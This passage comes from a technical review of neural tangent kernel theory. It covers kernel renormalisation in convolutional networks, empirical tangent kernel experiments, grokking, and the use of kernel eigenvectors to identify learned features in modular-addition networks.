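Aiudi and colleagues derived this form, which they call local kernel renormalisation, for nonlinear networks with one convolutional layer. They used the same kind of Gaussian approximation as Pacelli and colleagues.

At infinite width, qᵢⱼ is 1 for i = j and 0 otherwise, because the output weights at different patches are independent. The lazy kernel therefore compares each patch only with the patch in the same position of the other image. If one photograph has a wheel at the lower left and another has one at the lower right, the similarity between the wheels does not contribute to the kernel. When P is comparable to N, training can increase the weight qᵢⱼ of a pair of patches whose similarity helps predict the labels.

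| One hidden layer | Lazy kernel | Kernel at finite P/N | Adjustable numbers with four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | K | qK | 1 |
| Local filters, not shared | average of Kᵢᵢ | average of qᵢKᵢᵢ | 4 |
| Convolutional | average of Kᵢᵢ | (1/n) Σᵢⱼ qᵢⱼKᵢⱼ | 10 |

The middle row shows why this prediction depends on the architecture. If each patch has its own filter, the responses at different patches are independent, so Kᵢⱼ is zero for i ≠ j and only the four diagonal weights remain. Without weight sharing, the network cannot learn from resemblances between different positions, however it is trained. Convolutional and locally connected networks have the same infinite-width kernel, so they are indistinguishable in the lazy limit.

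Aiudi and colleagues were trying to explain why, in earlier large-scale experiments, infinite-width kernels tended to beat finite fully connected networks, whereas finite convolutional networks often beat their infinite-width limits. They trained networks on 500 greyscale CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes. They kept the variance of the output weights small so that the average prediction dominated the error. The fully connected network's error fell steadily with width towards its infinite-width value. The convolutional networks did best at around 50 channels, where they beat their infinite-width limit.

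This fits the theory well, but the networks had a single hidden layer and non-overlapping filters. Baglioni and colleagues have since extended local renormalisation to deep convolutional networks.

### Rescaled and reshaped at once

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish theories that rescale the kernel from theories in which its shape adapts. In the linear network, both descriptions can be true at once because they concern different kernels.

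The average similarity matrix of the hidden layer, (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ, compares the network's internal representations of the training inputs. Before training it equals K. Fitting the labels requires (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ = y, which fixes one combination of the N vectors and leaves the other N − 1 random. The average after training is therefore

(1 − 1/N) K + yyᵀ/(qN)

Suppose N = 1,000, P = 500, the labels are ±1, and y is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue 1/3. Then r = 3 and q = 1.5, as before. The extra term changes each entry of the matrix by less than 0.001, but all 250,000 changes line up with the labels. Together they add P/(qN) = 1/3 to the eigenvalue of y, which doubles it. The representation has changed shape considerably in one direction, while the renormalised kernel, which describes the predictions of the whole ensemble of trained networks, has grown by half in every direction.

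*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* extends the similarity formula to deeper networks and several outputs, again with a correction of order 1/N along the labels. In the proportional limit, each entry of this correction is small, but the change along the labels is large. Aiudi and colleagues miss this large change when they take the small entries as evidence that the representations of fully connected networks barely change.

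Adaptive theories work with the similarity matrices directly. *Separation of scales and a thermodynamic description of feature learning* treats the preactivations within each layer as Gaussian, with a kernel that depends on the data and on the neighbouring layers. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) traces the adaptation to random fluctuations of the kernel, which give the network flexibility to fit the data, and finds that a smaller output scale strengthens it. These theories keep more information than a rescaling factor does, but they have many more unknowns. For ten layers and 1,000 examples, Baglioni and colleagues solve for ten numbers, whereas an adaptive theory requires solving for ten matrices with a million entries each.

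Naveh and Ringel (2021), in *A self consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects*, take another route. They keep the lazy kernel and shift the target instead. The average prediction is

f(x₀) = Δ(x₀) + K(x₀, ·)(K_D + κI)⁻¹(y − Δ)

where the shift Δ depends on the errors that remain after training and on how far the random network departs from a Gaussian. Since the errors depend on Δ in turn, the two have to be solved together. The corrections need not be small.

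They applied this to a linear convolutional network learning from a teacher, a single-filter network of the same kind that supplies the labels. With 30 patches of 30 coordinates each, the lazy kernel needs on the order of 900 examples. The theory predicts that a network with N channels needs on the order of √(900N), up to a factor that depends on the noise, so 16 channels would need about 120. The predicted errors matched those of trained networks more closely as the dataset grew.

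The hidden weights also showed a sharp transition at a critical number of channels, 473 in one example. Above this number, the weights of a single trained network looked like random noise. Below it, one direction stood out from the noise and overlapped with the teacher's filter. Averaging over many trained networks revealed a trace of the filter both above and below this number.

Training can also do more than rescale the kernel in some fully connected networks. Naveh and Ringel consider a network that adds up the squares (w·x)² of its neurons' preactivations, with every output weight fixed at +1, and learns a target that is one such square. In d dimensions, the lazy kernel needs on the order of d² examples and the trained network only about 2d, a threshold their equations reproduce. For d = 100, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 200. The kernel does not include the constraint that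 a sum of squares cannot be negative. The result of Aiudi and colleagues still holds for fully connected networks with trainable output weights and the standard scaling.

### Sudden features

Greenspan and colleagues review a study that uses an adaptive-kernel theory to explain grokking, the delayed onset of generalisation, as a first-order phase transition, like the freezing of water. After the transition, the hidden layer's kernel contains new features aligned with the teacher, and these change how many examples the network needs.

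A caricature shows where the delay could come from. Let m, between 0 and 1, measure how closely a neuron's weights align with the useful direction. Alignment has a cost under the prior, say m², because random weights rarely align. It also reduces the error, and for a nonlinear target this benefit may start slowly, say as bm⁴, where b grows with the amount of data. The network then tends to minimise

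m² − bm⁴

At b = 0.8 the unaligned state m = 0 is best. At b = 1.5 full alignment is better, with a value of −0.5, but a network at m = 0 must first cross a barrier of height 0.17. It may stay at m = 0 for a long time until training noise carries it over the barrier. If the benefit also grew as m², there would be no barrier.

Equilibrium theory can predict when the aligned state becomes favourable and whether a barrier separates it from the unaligned one, but not how many training steps the transition takes.

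Greenspan and colleagues also describe heuristic scaling arguments that estimate the dataset sizes and widths at which different kinds of feature learning begin. The equation for q gives a simple estimate of this type for rescaling. The kernel departs clearly from the lazy one when (P/N)|r − 1| is about 1. For an unusual target with r = 100, this happens at P/N = 0.01, where q is 1.6. Greenspan and colleagues point out that, because of such thresholds, interpretability tools that assume stable features may fail on networks trained with too little data.

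### Equilibrium and ordinary training

All these calculations describe weights drawn from an equilibrium distribution. Naveh and Ringel explain that noisy training samples this distribution exactly only if it uses the full dataset and a very small learning rate, and continues for a very long time. Ordinary training instead uses small batches, often with an adaptive optimiser, and stops long before equilibrium.

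The two kinds of training lead to different kernels even in the lazy limit, so we should not expect a theory built on the NNGP kernel to give the exact test error of a network trained by gradient descent.

The theory's qualitative predictions may carry over better to other training algorithms. Aiudi and colleagues trained networks with Adam on random inputs labelled by a linear rule, with P = N. As both grew, the entries of the fully connected network's similarity matrix changed less and less, while those of the convolutional network kept changing by a similar amount. The theory had predicted both trends, even though Adam does not sample from the equilibrium distribution. Baglioni and colleagues cite further work in which the training algorithm changed performance quantitatively but not qualitatively.

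The Adam experiment is encouraging but narrow. It used one hidden layer and an artificial task, and it tested how the changes scale with width rather than their exact size. Aiudi and colleagues acknowledge that practical optimisers might produce other forms of feature learning. Depth is a further difficulty, even with noisy training. Baglioni and colleagues found that networks with more than about five layers have metastable states, in which they can remain for a long time without reaching equilibrium.

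## Does a trained network act as a kernel machine, and with which kernel?

A trained network acts as a kernel machine if kernel regression with some kernel reproduces its predictions. For an infinitely wide lazy network, that kernel is the NTK. For a finite network there are four candidate kernels, and evidence for one often does not support another.

- The infinite-width kernel, either the NTK or the NNGP kernel, follows from the architecture and the variances of the initial weights.
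- The eNTK at initialisation comes from the random starting weights of one finite network. Regression with it amounts to training the linearised network.
- The eNTK after training comes from the final weights. Researchers also call it the after-kernel.
- An adapted kernel comes from a theory that predicts how training changes the kernel.

The empirical NTK hypothesis is that a trained network makes nearly the same predictions as kernel regression with its own after-kernel. It is much weaker than the lazy theory, because computing the after-kernel requires training the network first. The eNTK also depends on the parametrisation, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so two networks that compute the same function can have different kernels.

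The three theories have different implications for these candidates:

| Theory | Kernel fixed before training | After-kernel | Adapted kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections in width and depth | Nearly right if L/N is small | Overshoots slightly | Average of the initial and trained kernels |
| Infinite width with learned features | Wrong at every width | Exact at convergence with weight decay | Calculated from the data by DMFT |
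| Data reshape the kernel | Right up to a scale factor in simple fully connected networks, wrong in convolutional ones | No direct prediction | NNGP kernel, rescaled or reweighted patch by patch |

### Kernels fixed before training

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared networks with their infinite-width kernels on CIFAR-10. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 neurons, and the convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels. Some convolutional networks flattened the last layer into a list, which gave each image position its own output weights. Others averaged the last layer over all positions (global average pooling). The basic networks were trained with a small constant learning rate, squared error and no regularisation, the conditions the lazy theory assumes.

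The kernels outperformed the fully connected networks and the flattened convolutional ones, but not the convolutional networks with pooling. Large learning rates, weight decay and early stopping were not enough for the fully connected networks to match the kernel. They matched it only when Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of several networks, which removes the variation from random initial weights. In this case the kernel's predictions were roughly the networks' average, and the individual networks' predictions varied randomly around it. Averaging also improved the networks with pooling, which then performed much better than the best kernels.

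Large learning rates and weight decay also broke the match between networks and kernels. The ridge in NTK regression in effect penalises weights for moving away from their initial values, whereas weight decay pulls them towards zero, so the two favour different solutions. Weight decay alone added one or two percentage points of accuracy. Together with early stopping, it added 10 to 15 points for the flattened convolutional networks, making them more accurate than their kernels.

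The fully connected results fit the theory of Pacelli, Aiudi and their colleagues, in which data only rescale a fully connected network's kernel. The results for flattened networks are harder to explain, because the basic version performed worse than its kernel even though these networks have separate output weights at each position, like the convolutional networks that Aiudi and colleagues expect to benefit from finite width. However, the theory assumes weight decay, and with weight decay and early stopping the flattened networks outperformed their kernels.

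Samarin and colleagues tested the eNTK at initialisation on two well-known convolutional networks, LeNet (about 60,000 weights) and AlexNet (about 60 million). They trained each network and its linearised version with ordinary PyTorch initialisation, momentum and weight decay. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, and the last column is in percentage points.

| Network | Data | Linearised network | Trained network | Gap |
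|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 93.2 | 99.2 | 6.0 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | MNIST | 98.9 | 99.4 | 0.5 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 42.3 | 62.5 | 20.2 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 65.6 | 78.8 | 13.2 |
| AlexNet | Ten kinds of snake | 35.2 | 53.8 | 18.6 |
| AlexNet, 4 times wider | Ten kinds of snake | 39.2 | 57.0 | 17.8 |

At standard width, the linearised LeNet did little better on MNIST than logistic regression on the raw pixels. Extra width almost closed the gap on MNIST but closed only a third of it on CIFAR-10. The small change for AlexNet means little, because the snake test set has only 500 images, which makes each accuracy uncertain by about two percentage points.

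Part of the gap comes from a failure to fit the training data. The standard linearised LeNet reached only 42.9% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, where its 60,000 weights had to match 500,000 target values. Lee and colleagues had similar trouble with a linearised convolutional network with pooling, which reached only about 70% test accuracy after more than 10 million steps, below both the ordinary network and the infinite-width kernel. Very slow training under gradient descent, as well as a lack of learned features, can therefore make a linearised network do badly.

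### Learning curves and width

A comparison at one dataset size can also mislead, because a kernel that wins with 1,000 examples may lose with 100,000. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) therefore compares how quickly the test error falls as P grows. Vyas and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in computer-generated images like those in CIFAR-10. The network, its initial eNTK and its infinite-width NTK all used the lazy scaling and the same optimiser settings, so all three would have been identical at infinite width.

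If the error falls as P^(−β), halving it takes 2^(1/β) times as much data.

| Model | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| eNTK at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |

The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed the width, the learning rate or the optimiser. Its exponent was 0.276 with 16 channels in the first layer and 0.279 with 1,024. It was 0.262 with a learning rate ten times lower and 0.333 with a rate three times higher.

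Multiplying every eigenvalue of a fixed kernel by the same constant leaves its exponent unchanged, so this rescaling cannot explain the network's steeper learning curve. Either the kernel must change shape, or the network must do something that no fixed kernel can.

Vyas and colleagues also varied the width while keeping the number of examples at 4,000. As width increased, the initial eNTK's error fell steadily towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The network's error fell at first, then rose towards the same value from below. The rise was clearer in a five-layer network trained on 1,000 examples of house numbers, which they could widen further.

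As the lazy scaling implies, these networks learn features because their width is finite, and they gradually lose this ability as width increases. This agrees with theories that attribute feature learning to finite width, but it is not evidence against Yang and Hu, who use a different scaling.

### How far the kernel moves

Measuring how much the eNTK changes is a more direct way to check the theory of corrections in width and depth. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2020) cites a proof and experiments showing that, at fixed depth and under the lazy scaling, the kernel changes by at most order 1/N, so doubling the width halves this bound, as the theory requires.

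They trained fully connected ReLU and tanh networks of width 256 on 128 images of digits, varied the depth and the weight-variance constant C_W, and measured how much the kernel matrix changed relative to its initial size.

In the ordered phase, where C_W is small, the kernel changed little during training at any depth and was nearly the same for every random draw. But these networks had vanishing gradients, and by 20 layers most of them could no longer reach a low training error. In the chaotic phase, the kernel of a deep network varied widely between random draws and changed a lot during training. The variation grew exponentially with L/N, in line with Hanin and Nica's theorem for ReLU. Between the phases, where Roberts and Yaida recommend initializing a network, the kernel changed by much less than its own size, even in deep networks.

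This is good support for the first correction in networks that start near criticality, although 128 images is a small test. A nearly constant kernel doesn't show that training succeeded, because deep networks in the ordered phase follow the lazy theory but learn almost nothing.

The learning rate can matter as much as the shape of the network. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer network with 1,500 neurons on 2,000 artificial examples (P/N = 1.33). The target depended mainly on one direction in the 1,000-dimensional input space. Regression with the initial eNTK gave a test error of 0.319.

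| Training method | Learning rate | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5 | 0.364 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.369 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 |

In the first two cases, the distribution of the kernel's eigenvalues barely changed during training, and the network did worse than its initial kernel. With large steps or Adam, the distribution changed and the network did better. A dataset larger than the width was therefore not enough to make gradient descent learn useful features. Theories of the proportional limit describe noisy training at equilibrium, so their predictions may not apply to every optimiser.

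### When the kernel settles

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the eNTK of ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, over 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured change as the angle between kernel matrices treated as vectors, which ignores changes in overall scale. The kernel rotated quickly for the first two or three epochs, then continued at a slow, steady rate. Other convolutional networks behaved similarly, as did ResNet20 with a constant learning rate.

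Fort and colleagues also copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies on different random batches. Copies made very early ended up in separate regions of low error, with a barrier of high error on the straight line between their weights. For copies made after two to five epochs, around the time of the slowdown, the barrier almost disappeared.

To test how useful the kernel was at each stage, they then trained a network normally up to a chosen epoch, linearised it there, and finished training the linear model. After three or four epochs of normal training, the final error was at least three times lower than with the initial kernel. Linearising between epochs 30 and 90 gave about the same error as 200 epochs of normal training.

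The large learning rates of normal training only partly explain why the early kernels fell short. During the first few epochs, a nonlinear network still beat its linearised version when both continued training with very small steps.

However, the test favours late kernels, because a network linearised at epoch 90 starts with everything the network has learned by then. A network linearised at the last epoch would match the original perfectly without further training, even if its kernel were useless. Vyas and colleagues removed this advantage by extracting the kernel at different times and fitting it to the training data from scratch.

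The extracted kernel hardly improved for about half an epoch. Its test error then fell along a straight line on a log-log plot until the training error dropped below 5%, at epoch 32. The paper concludes that the kernel has no early "phase transition" into a slower stage.

The measurements by Fort and colleagues and by Vyas and colleagues can both be right. Suppose the kernel's error falls as the inverse square root of the training time. It then drops by 29% each time the training time doubles, whether from epoch 1 to 2 or from epoch 16 to 32. This looks like a fast start followed by a long, slow tail on ordinary axes, but is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Vyas and colleagues consider the two sets of results compatible for this reason.

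The choice matters to anyone who treats the late kernel as fixed. *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026), a physics application, cites work that assumes the eNTK is constant after an initial transient and solves the rest of training analytically. This can approximate the remaining dynamics well, but the features may still be improving.

### What a match with the after-kernel shows

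Vyas and colleagues trained a network on a set of examples and then fitted its after-kernel to the same set. The kernel's accuracy was very close to the network's. It was also close when they fitted the kernel to an equal number of fresh examples, so the match did not depend on reusing the training data. This supports the empirical NTK hypothesis.

In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026), a more recent example from materials science, a network predicts a critical temperature with an error of 2.11 K. Regression with the trained kernel (the after-kernel) has an error of 2.24 K, about 6% more, while the untrained kernel's error is 21.7 K. The after-kernel therefore retains almost all of the network's advantage over the untrained kernel.

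One reason for such a match is that the last part of training is nearly linear. Once the kernel has stopped changing, the network corrects its remaining errors exactly as a kernel machine would. But the earlier, nonlinear part of training produces the after-kernel. A close match therefore indicates that the kernel contains the learned features, but it doesn't explain why training produced those features rather than others.

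Training with weight decay can guarantee that the network matches the kernel machine, because Lauditi and colleagues' formula is exact for a ReLU network without biases once its weights have stopped changing. Such a network would match even if no stage of its training had been linear, so an experiment without weight decay is more informative.

The after-kernel also depends on how much data the network was trained on. Vyas and colleagues extracted after-kernels from networks trained on up to 1,024,000 examples and fitted each kernel to only 500. Performance kept improving as the network's training set grew. When they fixed the after-kernel and fitted it to more examples, the error fell slowly, with exponents of 0.103 and 0.097 for kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 examples, respectively.

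Those exponents are lower than the initial kernel's 0.185 because a trained kernel already contains information from its training set. Its error starts lower, and extra examples reduce it less. A lower exponent therefore does not imply a worse kernel, and the kernel trained on 64,000 examples performed better than the one trained on 16,000 despite its slightly lower exponent. Because the kernel changes with the size of the training set, a theory of the network's learning curve has to predict a different kernel for each P.

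### Newer tests, from simulated data to language models

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) challenged the lazy theory in a setting that should have favored it. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, they trained networks with layers of 10,000 neurons on about 670 examples with 15 input coordinates. They drew the correct outputs from a Gaussian process whose covariance was an NTK, and repeated the experiment 50 times.

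| Predictor | Error with one hidden layer | Error with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| NTK used to generate the data, or its two-layer version | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| NNGP kernel | 0.063 | 0.064 |

The networks' errors were about three times as large as the kernels'. Adding a layer reduced the network's error by 7% but barely affected the NTK's. The NNGP kernel, which does not account for training, did as well as the NTK. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between networks and NTK regression does not hold well in practice.

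The experiment is weaker evidence against the equivalence than it looks. No predictor can be expected to beat the kernel that generated the data, so a network could at best match it. A single wide network's predictions also depend on its random initial function, which kernel regression leaves out. That is unlikely to account for a threefold gap, but incomplete training could, because gradient descent learns modes with small eigenvalues slowly and the equivalence theorem applies only after training has converged. A Laplace kernel, which has no connection with neural networks, also beat the networks, with an error of 0.104. Liu and colleagues trained the two-layer networks for 6,000 epochs and the one-layer networks for 3,000, so longer training might also explain the 7% improvement.

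Training time also complicates a comparison on neural fields, which are networks that store an image by mapping each position to a colour. In *Kernel Reboot*, Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues (2026) trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 neurons on a photograph of a flower. They measured quality in decibels, where 10 more decibels mean a tenth of the squared error. After 1,000 steps the network reproduced the full image at 32.1 decibels, while a fixed kernel with training time limited to 1,000 iterations reached 18.9, so the network had about a twentieth of the kernel's squared error. With unlimited training time the kernel reached 101.8 decibels, but near-perfect recall of known pixels is not evidence of generalisation.

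Mallak and colleagues then hid the centre of the picture. Inside the hole, NTK regression scored 12.1 decibels and the network 9.0, so the kernel's squared error was about half the network's. But the network filled the hole with flower-like shapes, while the kernel produced a blur. A blur is a safe guess under squared error, and they judged the network's picture to be better. They tested only one image and trained the network for only 1,000 steps. Still, two predictors with similar average errors can clearly have learned different things.

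Published measurements are more limited for transformers. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks the eNTK of a vision transformer over 800 epochs. The kernel approaches a fixed reference kernel within about 50 epochs, and its entries look constant from epoch 219. This is consistent with a kernel that changes early and then stabilizes. But the kernel covers only ten training images, so it has only 55 distinct entries, and a plot on ordinary axes can hide slow improvement.

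Fine-tuning a language model is a more promising setting for a fixed kernel, because the model starts from pretrained weights and its initial gradients already contain learned features. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) finds that the eNTK changes in size during fine-tuning but barely in direction, with a cosine similarity to the initial kernel above 0.99. The paper uses this result to justify estimating the value of training data from the initial kernel alone.

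A network can learn substantially in a few directions while the cosine between its old and new kernels stays above 0.99. In the earlier example of a linear network with 500 training inputs, fitting the labels doubled the hidden-layer kernel's eigenvalue along the labels. If the 500 eigenvalues average 1, the cosine is above 0.999, because the other 499 eigenvalues hardly change. The kernel distance of Fort and colleagues is also based on this cosine, so it can miss the same changes. A more sensitive test would compare predictions, or measure the kernel along the directions relevant to the task.

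Two theoretical papers describe when fine-tuning should stay close to linear. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel is stable for sufficiently wide networks that include pretrained transformer decoders. According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), a penalty that keeps the model close to its pretrained state can hold fine-tuning in the linear regime. Neither result implies that pretraining was lazy. Yang and Hu's theorem suggests that lazy pretraining would have produced no learned features to reuse.

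### Testing the averaged and adapted kernels

None of these experiments tests Roberts and Yaida's averaged kernel. Comparing classification accuracy could easily miss the difference between this kernel and the initial or trained one. In the earlier one-weight example, the network and all three kernels gave positive outputs, so they would all give the same label if a positive output meant "dog".

A direct test would be to train networks with a small L/N and compare their numerical outputs with those of regression on each of the three kernels. Regression on the averaged kernel should match the networks most closely, and its error should shrink roughly in proportion to the square of the kernel's movement. The test would also require the full formula for the chosen training procedure.

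Vyas and colleagues report related evidence against applying the first correction to practical networks. Some extensions of the lazy theory let the eNTK change but fix the higher-order counterparts that govern its change at their initial values. In their experiments, these counterparts also changed significantly, and models that kept them fixed did not match the trained network. Roberts and Yaida's theory may still be accurate for networks whose kernels change only slightly.

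The adaptive kernels of Lauditi and colleagues have passed more direct tests, but only on up to about 1,000 images, whereas the after-kernels that Vyas and colleagues measured were still improving at a million images.

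## Do the eigenvectors of the empirical tangent kernel show learned features?

A close match between a network and its after-kernel doesn't show what the network has learned. The kernel is a table of similarities between pairs of inputs. For 1,000 inputs it has a million entries, too many to read directly. Its eigenvectors may be easier to interpret.

An eigenvector ψ of the eNTK Θ over P inputs has one entry for each input. If the entries are large for photographs with wheels and small for the rest, ψ works as a wheel detector. It also gives any new input x the score Σ_ν ψ(x_ν)Θ(x_ν, x). Lin (2025) conjectures in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* that the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues match features that people can recognise.

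Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, usually look for features in the activations. Their standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation pattern as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. The features it finds depend on the length of the list. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger SAE. Lin cites evidence that such lists are incomplete and not unique as a reason to try a very different approach.

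The theory offers limited support for the conjecture. Under gradient flow, an error along the eigenvector ψ shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so a large eigenvalue marks an output pattern that the network can change quickly, but not necessarily one it uses. In the lazy regime, the eigenvectors are the same before and after training, so they cannot show learning. Lin's networks are outside that regime, and Lin presents the idea as an empirical conjecture, without a derivation.

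### Computing eigenvectors without the Jacobian

With P inputs and C classes, the eNTK has a C × C block for each pair of inputs, and Lin reduces this to an ordinary matrix in two ways. The per-class kernel uses the derivatives of a single output. The flattened kernel treats every combination of input and class as a separate row, which gives a PC × PC matrix.

Either version can also be restricted to the weights of one layer. These layerwise kernels sum to the full kernel and can differ greatly in size. *Train Faster, Perform Better* (2024) computed them for BERT, a transformer language model, during training. In each layer, the largest eigenvalue was often 100 to 10,000 times the others. It started large and fell in the early layers, and started small and grew in the deep layers. The leading eigenvectors of the full kernel may therefore reflect whichever layer has the largest gradients at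 that point in training.

For 1,000 inputs, 100 classes and 100 million parameters, the Jacobian J has 10¹³ entries. Lin calculates that it would fill 40,000 GB at four bytes per entry. The flattened kernel JJᵀ is a thousand times smaller, at 40 GB, but the obvious way to compute it requires computing J first.

Lin avoids storing either matrix by using Lanczos iteration, which needs only the product of the kernel with a vector v:

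Θv = J(Jᵀv)

The vector v assigns a number to each input and class. Jᵀv sums the gradients, weighted by those numbers, into a single direction in weight space, which takes only 0.4 GB to store. Multiplying by J then gives the change in every output when the weights move in that direction. Standard software for differentiating networks can do both steps in small batches.

Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the kernel amplifies its components along the leading eigenvectors. If two eigenvalues are 10 and 5, ten multiplications increase the first component 1,024-fold relative to the second. Lanczos iteration combines the intermediate vectors to find several eigenvectors at once, and Lin uses 2k multiplications to approximate the top k. A language model has one class per vocabulary item, but its outputs are a fixed linear function of the last hidden layer. Lin therefore uses the gradients of that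 much smaller layer and converts the eigenvectors afterwards.

Novak and colleagues provide faster methods for researchers who need the whole kernel. One exploits repetition in the derivatives. In a layer that multiplies 1,000 activations by a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, the table of derivatives has a billion entries, but each is either zero or a copy of one of the 1,000 activations. Using the same hardware as an earlier study, Novak and colleagues could compute the eNTK of a convolutional network with at least 256 times as many parameters.

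### Modular addition in a small network

Lin first tests a network whose solution is already known. The task is to add two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 28 and give the remainder after division by p = 29 (unrelated to the dataset size P). The network has 512 hidden neurons and the activation function σ(h) = h². Lin trained it on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. It reached perfect accuracy on the training pairs first, then grokked, going from 0% to 100% accuracy on the other pairs between epochs 75 and 100.

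According to earlier work that Lin attributes to Gromov, the trained neurons compute waves such as cos(2πka/29) and cos(2πkb/29), with some phase shift. Squaring the sum of two waves gives

(cos α + cos β)² = 1 + ½cos 2α + ½cos 2β + cos(α + β) + cos(α − β)

so the hidden layer also contains waves in a + b and a − b. The output weights combine the waves in a + b so that they reinforce one another at the correct answer, while the other terms mostly cancel.

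There are 14 distinct frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, so each family of waves has 28 members. After training, the per-class kernel has two blocks of 56 eigenvectors, each followed by a sharp drop in the eigenvalues. Lin measured how much each block overlaps with each family, on a scale where 28 means the block contains the whole family.

| Eigenvectors | Overlap with waves in a | Overlap with waves in a + b | Overlap with random vectors |
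|---|---|---|---|
| First block of 56 | 27.54 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| Second block of 56 | 0.27 | 26.53 | 1.80 |

The first block also contains the waves in b, and the second also contains the waves in a − b. The random scores match the value expected by chance, 28 × 56/841 ≈ 1.9. Lin also found two blocks of the expected size for p = 19, 23 and 31.

The first block is no evidence of learning, because it already matches the waves in a and b before training. Lin explains this from the form of the first layer's kernel, and the full kernel is just as simple at large width. For each class it is

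Θ(x, x′) = A + B(x·x′)²

where A and B are constants and x·x′ counts the numbers that two pairs have in common. It is 2 for identical pairs, 1 if only a or only b agrees, and 0 otherwise. Apart from a constant eigenvector, the functions of a alone and of b alone have eigenvalue 31B and fill 56 dimensions. The other 784 dimensions all have eigenvalue 2B.

The kernel at initialisation does not seem to predict the network's use of waves, although Lin suggests that it perhaps could have. Since a takes only 29 values, any function of a that averages to zero is a combination of the 28 waves in a. The first block therefore matches the waves simply because it consists of functions of one number. Shuffling the 29 values of a would scramble the waves but leave the initial kernel unchanged, so that kernel does not distinguish waves from other functions of a that average to zero.

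The second block does show learning. Before training, the kernel should not favor any of the 784 remaining dimensions, and 56 chosen at random would have an overlap of about 2 with the waves in a + b. Lin finds that the overlap starts small and rises smoothly until about the end of grokking, with the fastest rise near the onset.

### Labels, features and grokking

Lin credits Baratin and colleagues and Atanasov and colleagues with showing that the eNTK's leading directions can align with the labels during training. The waves in a + b can be combined into any function of the correct answer that averages to zero, so the overlap of 26.53 is an example of this alignment. The waves in a − b are more informative because a − b is statistically independent of the correct answer over all 841 pairs. The kernel therefore contains an intermediate result of the network's calculation as well as the correct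 answer.

The experiment also bears on an account of grokking by Kumar and colleagues, who describe it as a passage from lazy training to feature learning. The formula for the initial kernel shows why this network needs such a passage. A pair outside the training set shares at most one number with any training pair, so regression with the initial kernel gives each class a score of the form

c + g(a) + h(b)

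with different c, g and h for each class. For a given a, each answer occurs for exactly one b. If that pair is missing from the training set, its correct answer never occurs among the training pairs with the same a, or among those with the same b. The correct class therefore tends to score lower than classes that do occur there. A frozen kernel should do worse than guessing, which would be right about 3% of the time, and Lin's network does score 0% before it groks. To generalise, it needs a kernel that treats pairs with the same sum as similar, and the second block provides one.

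This supports the account for modular addition but doesn't explain how long the delay lasts. Neither does the Bayesian phase-transition theory, which describes only equilibrium. The smooth rise in overlap suggests that the two stages are not cleanly separated and that the kernel was already changing while test accuracy was still zero.

### A transformer with its own choice of frequencies

Lin's second test uses a one-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations, four attention heads and 256 hidden neurons, trained on half of the pairs. Nanda and colleagues had already found that transformers trained on this task use only a few frequencies, which vary with the random seed. In Lin's main run the frequencies were k = 1 and k = 12, so each family had four waves.

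Lin analysed each layer separately because their kernels differed in size by orders of magnitude. The top five eigenvectors for the attention block's value and output weights had an overlap of 3.86 out of 4 with the waves cos(2πka/29) + cos(2πkb/29) and the corresponding sines. The overlap was 3.89 for the hidden neurons' input weights and 3.90 for their output weights. The eigenvectors for the unembedding matrix, which converts the final activations into a score for each answer, had an overlap of 3.97 with the waves in a + b. Random vectors had overlaps of at most 0.16.

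This is a stricter test than the first, because the four waves span only four of the 28 dimensions of the space of label functions. A kernel that only aligned with the labels would not be expected to favour frequencies 1 and 12.

Lin repeated the experiment with four more seeds, stopping each run after 4,000 epochs. We can compare each network's overlap with the waves in a + b, as a share of the maximum, to how well the network had learned the task.

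| Frequencies used | Test accuracy | Overlap at the unembedding matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 71% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 80% |
| 2 | 100% | 99% |

The overlap rises with accuracy, as it should if the eigenvectors reflect learned features. However, four runs are too few to rule out that the rise comes from using fewer frequencies.

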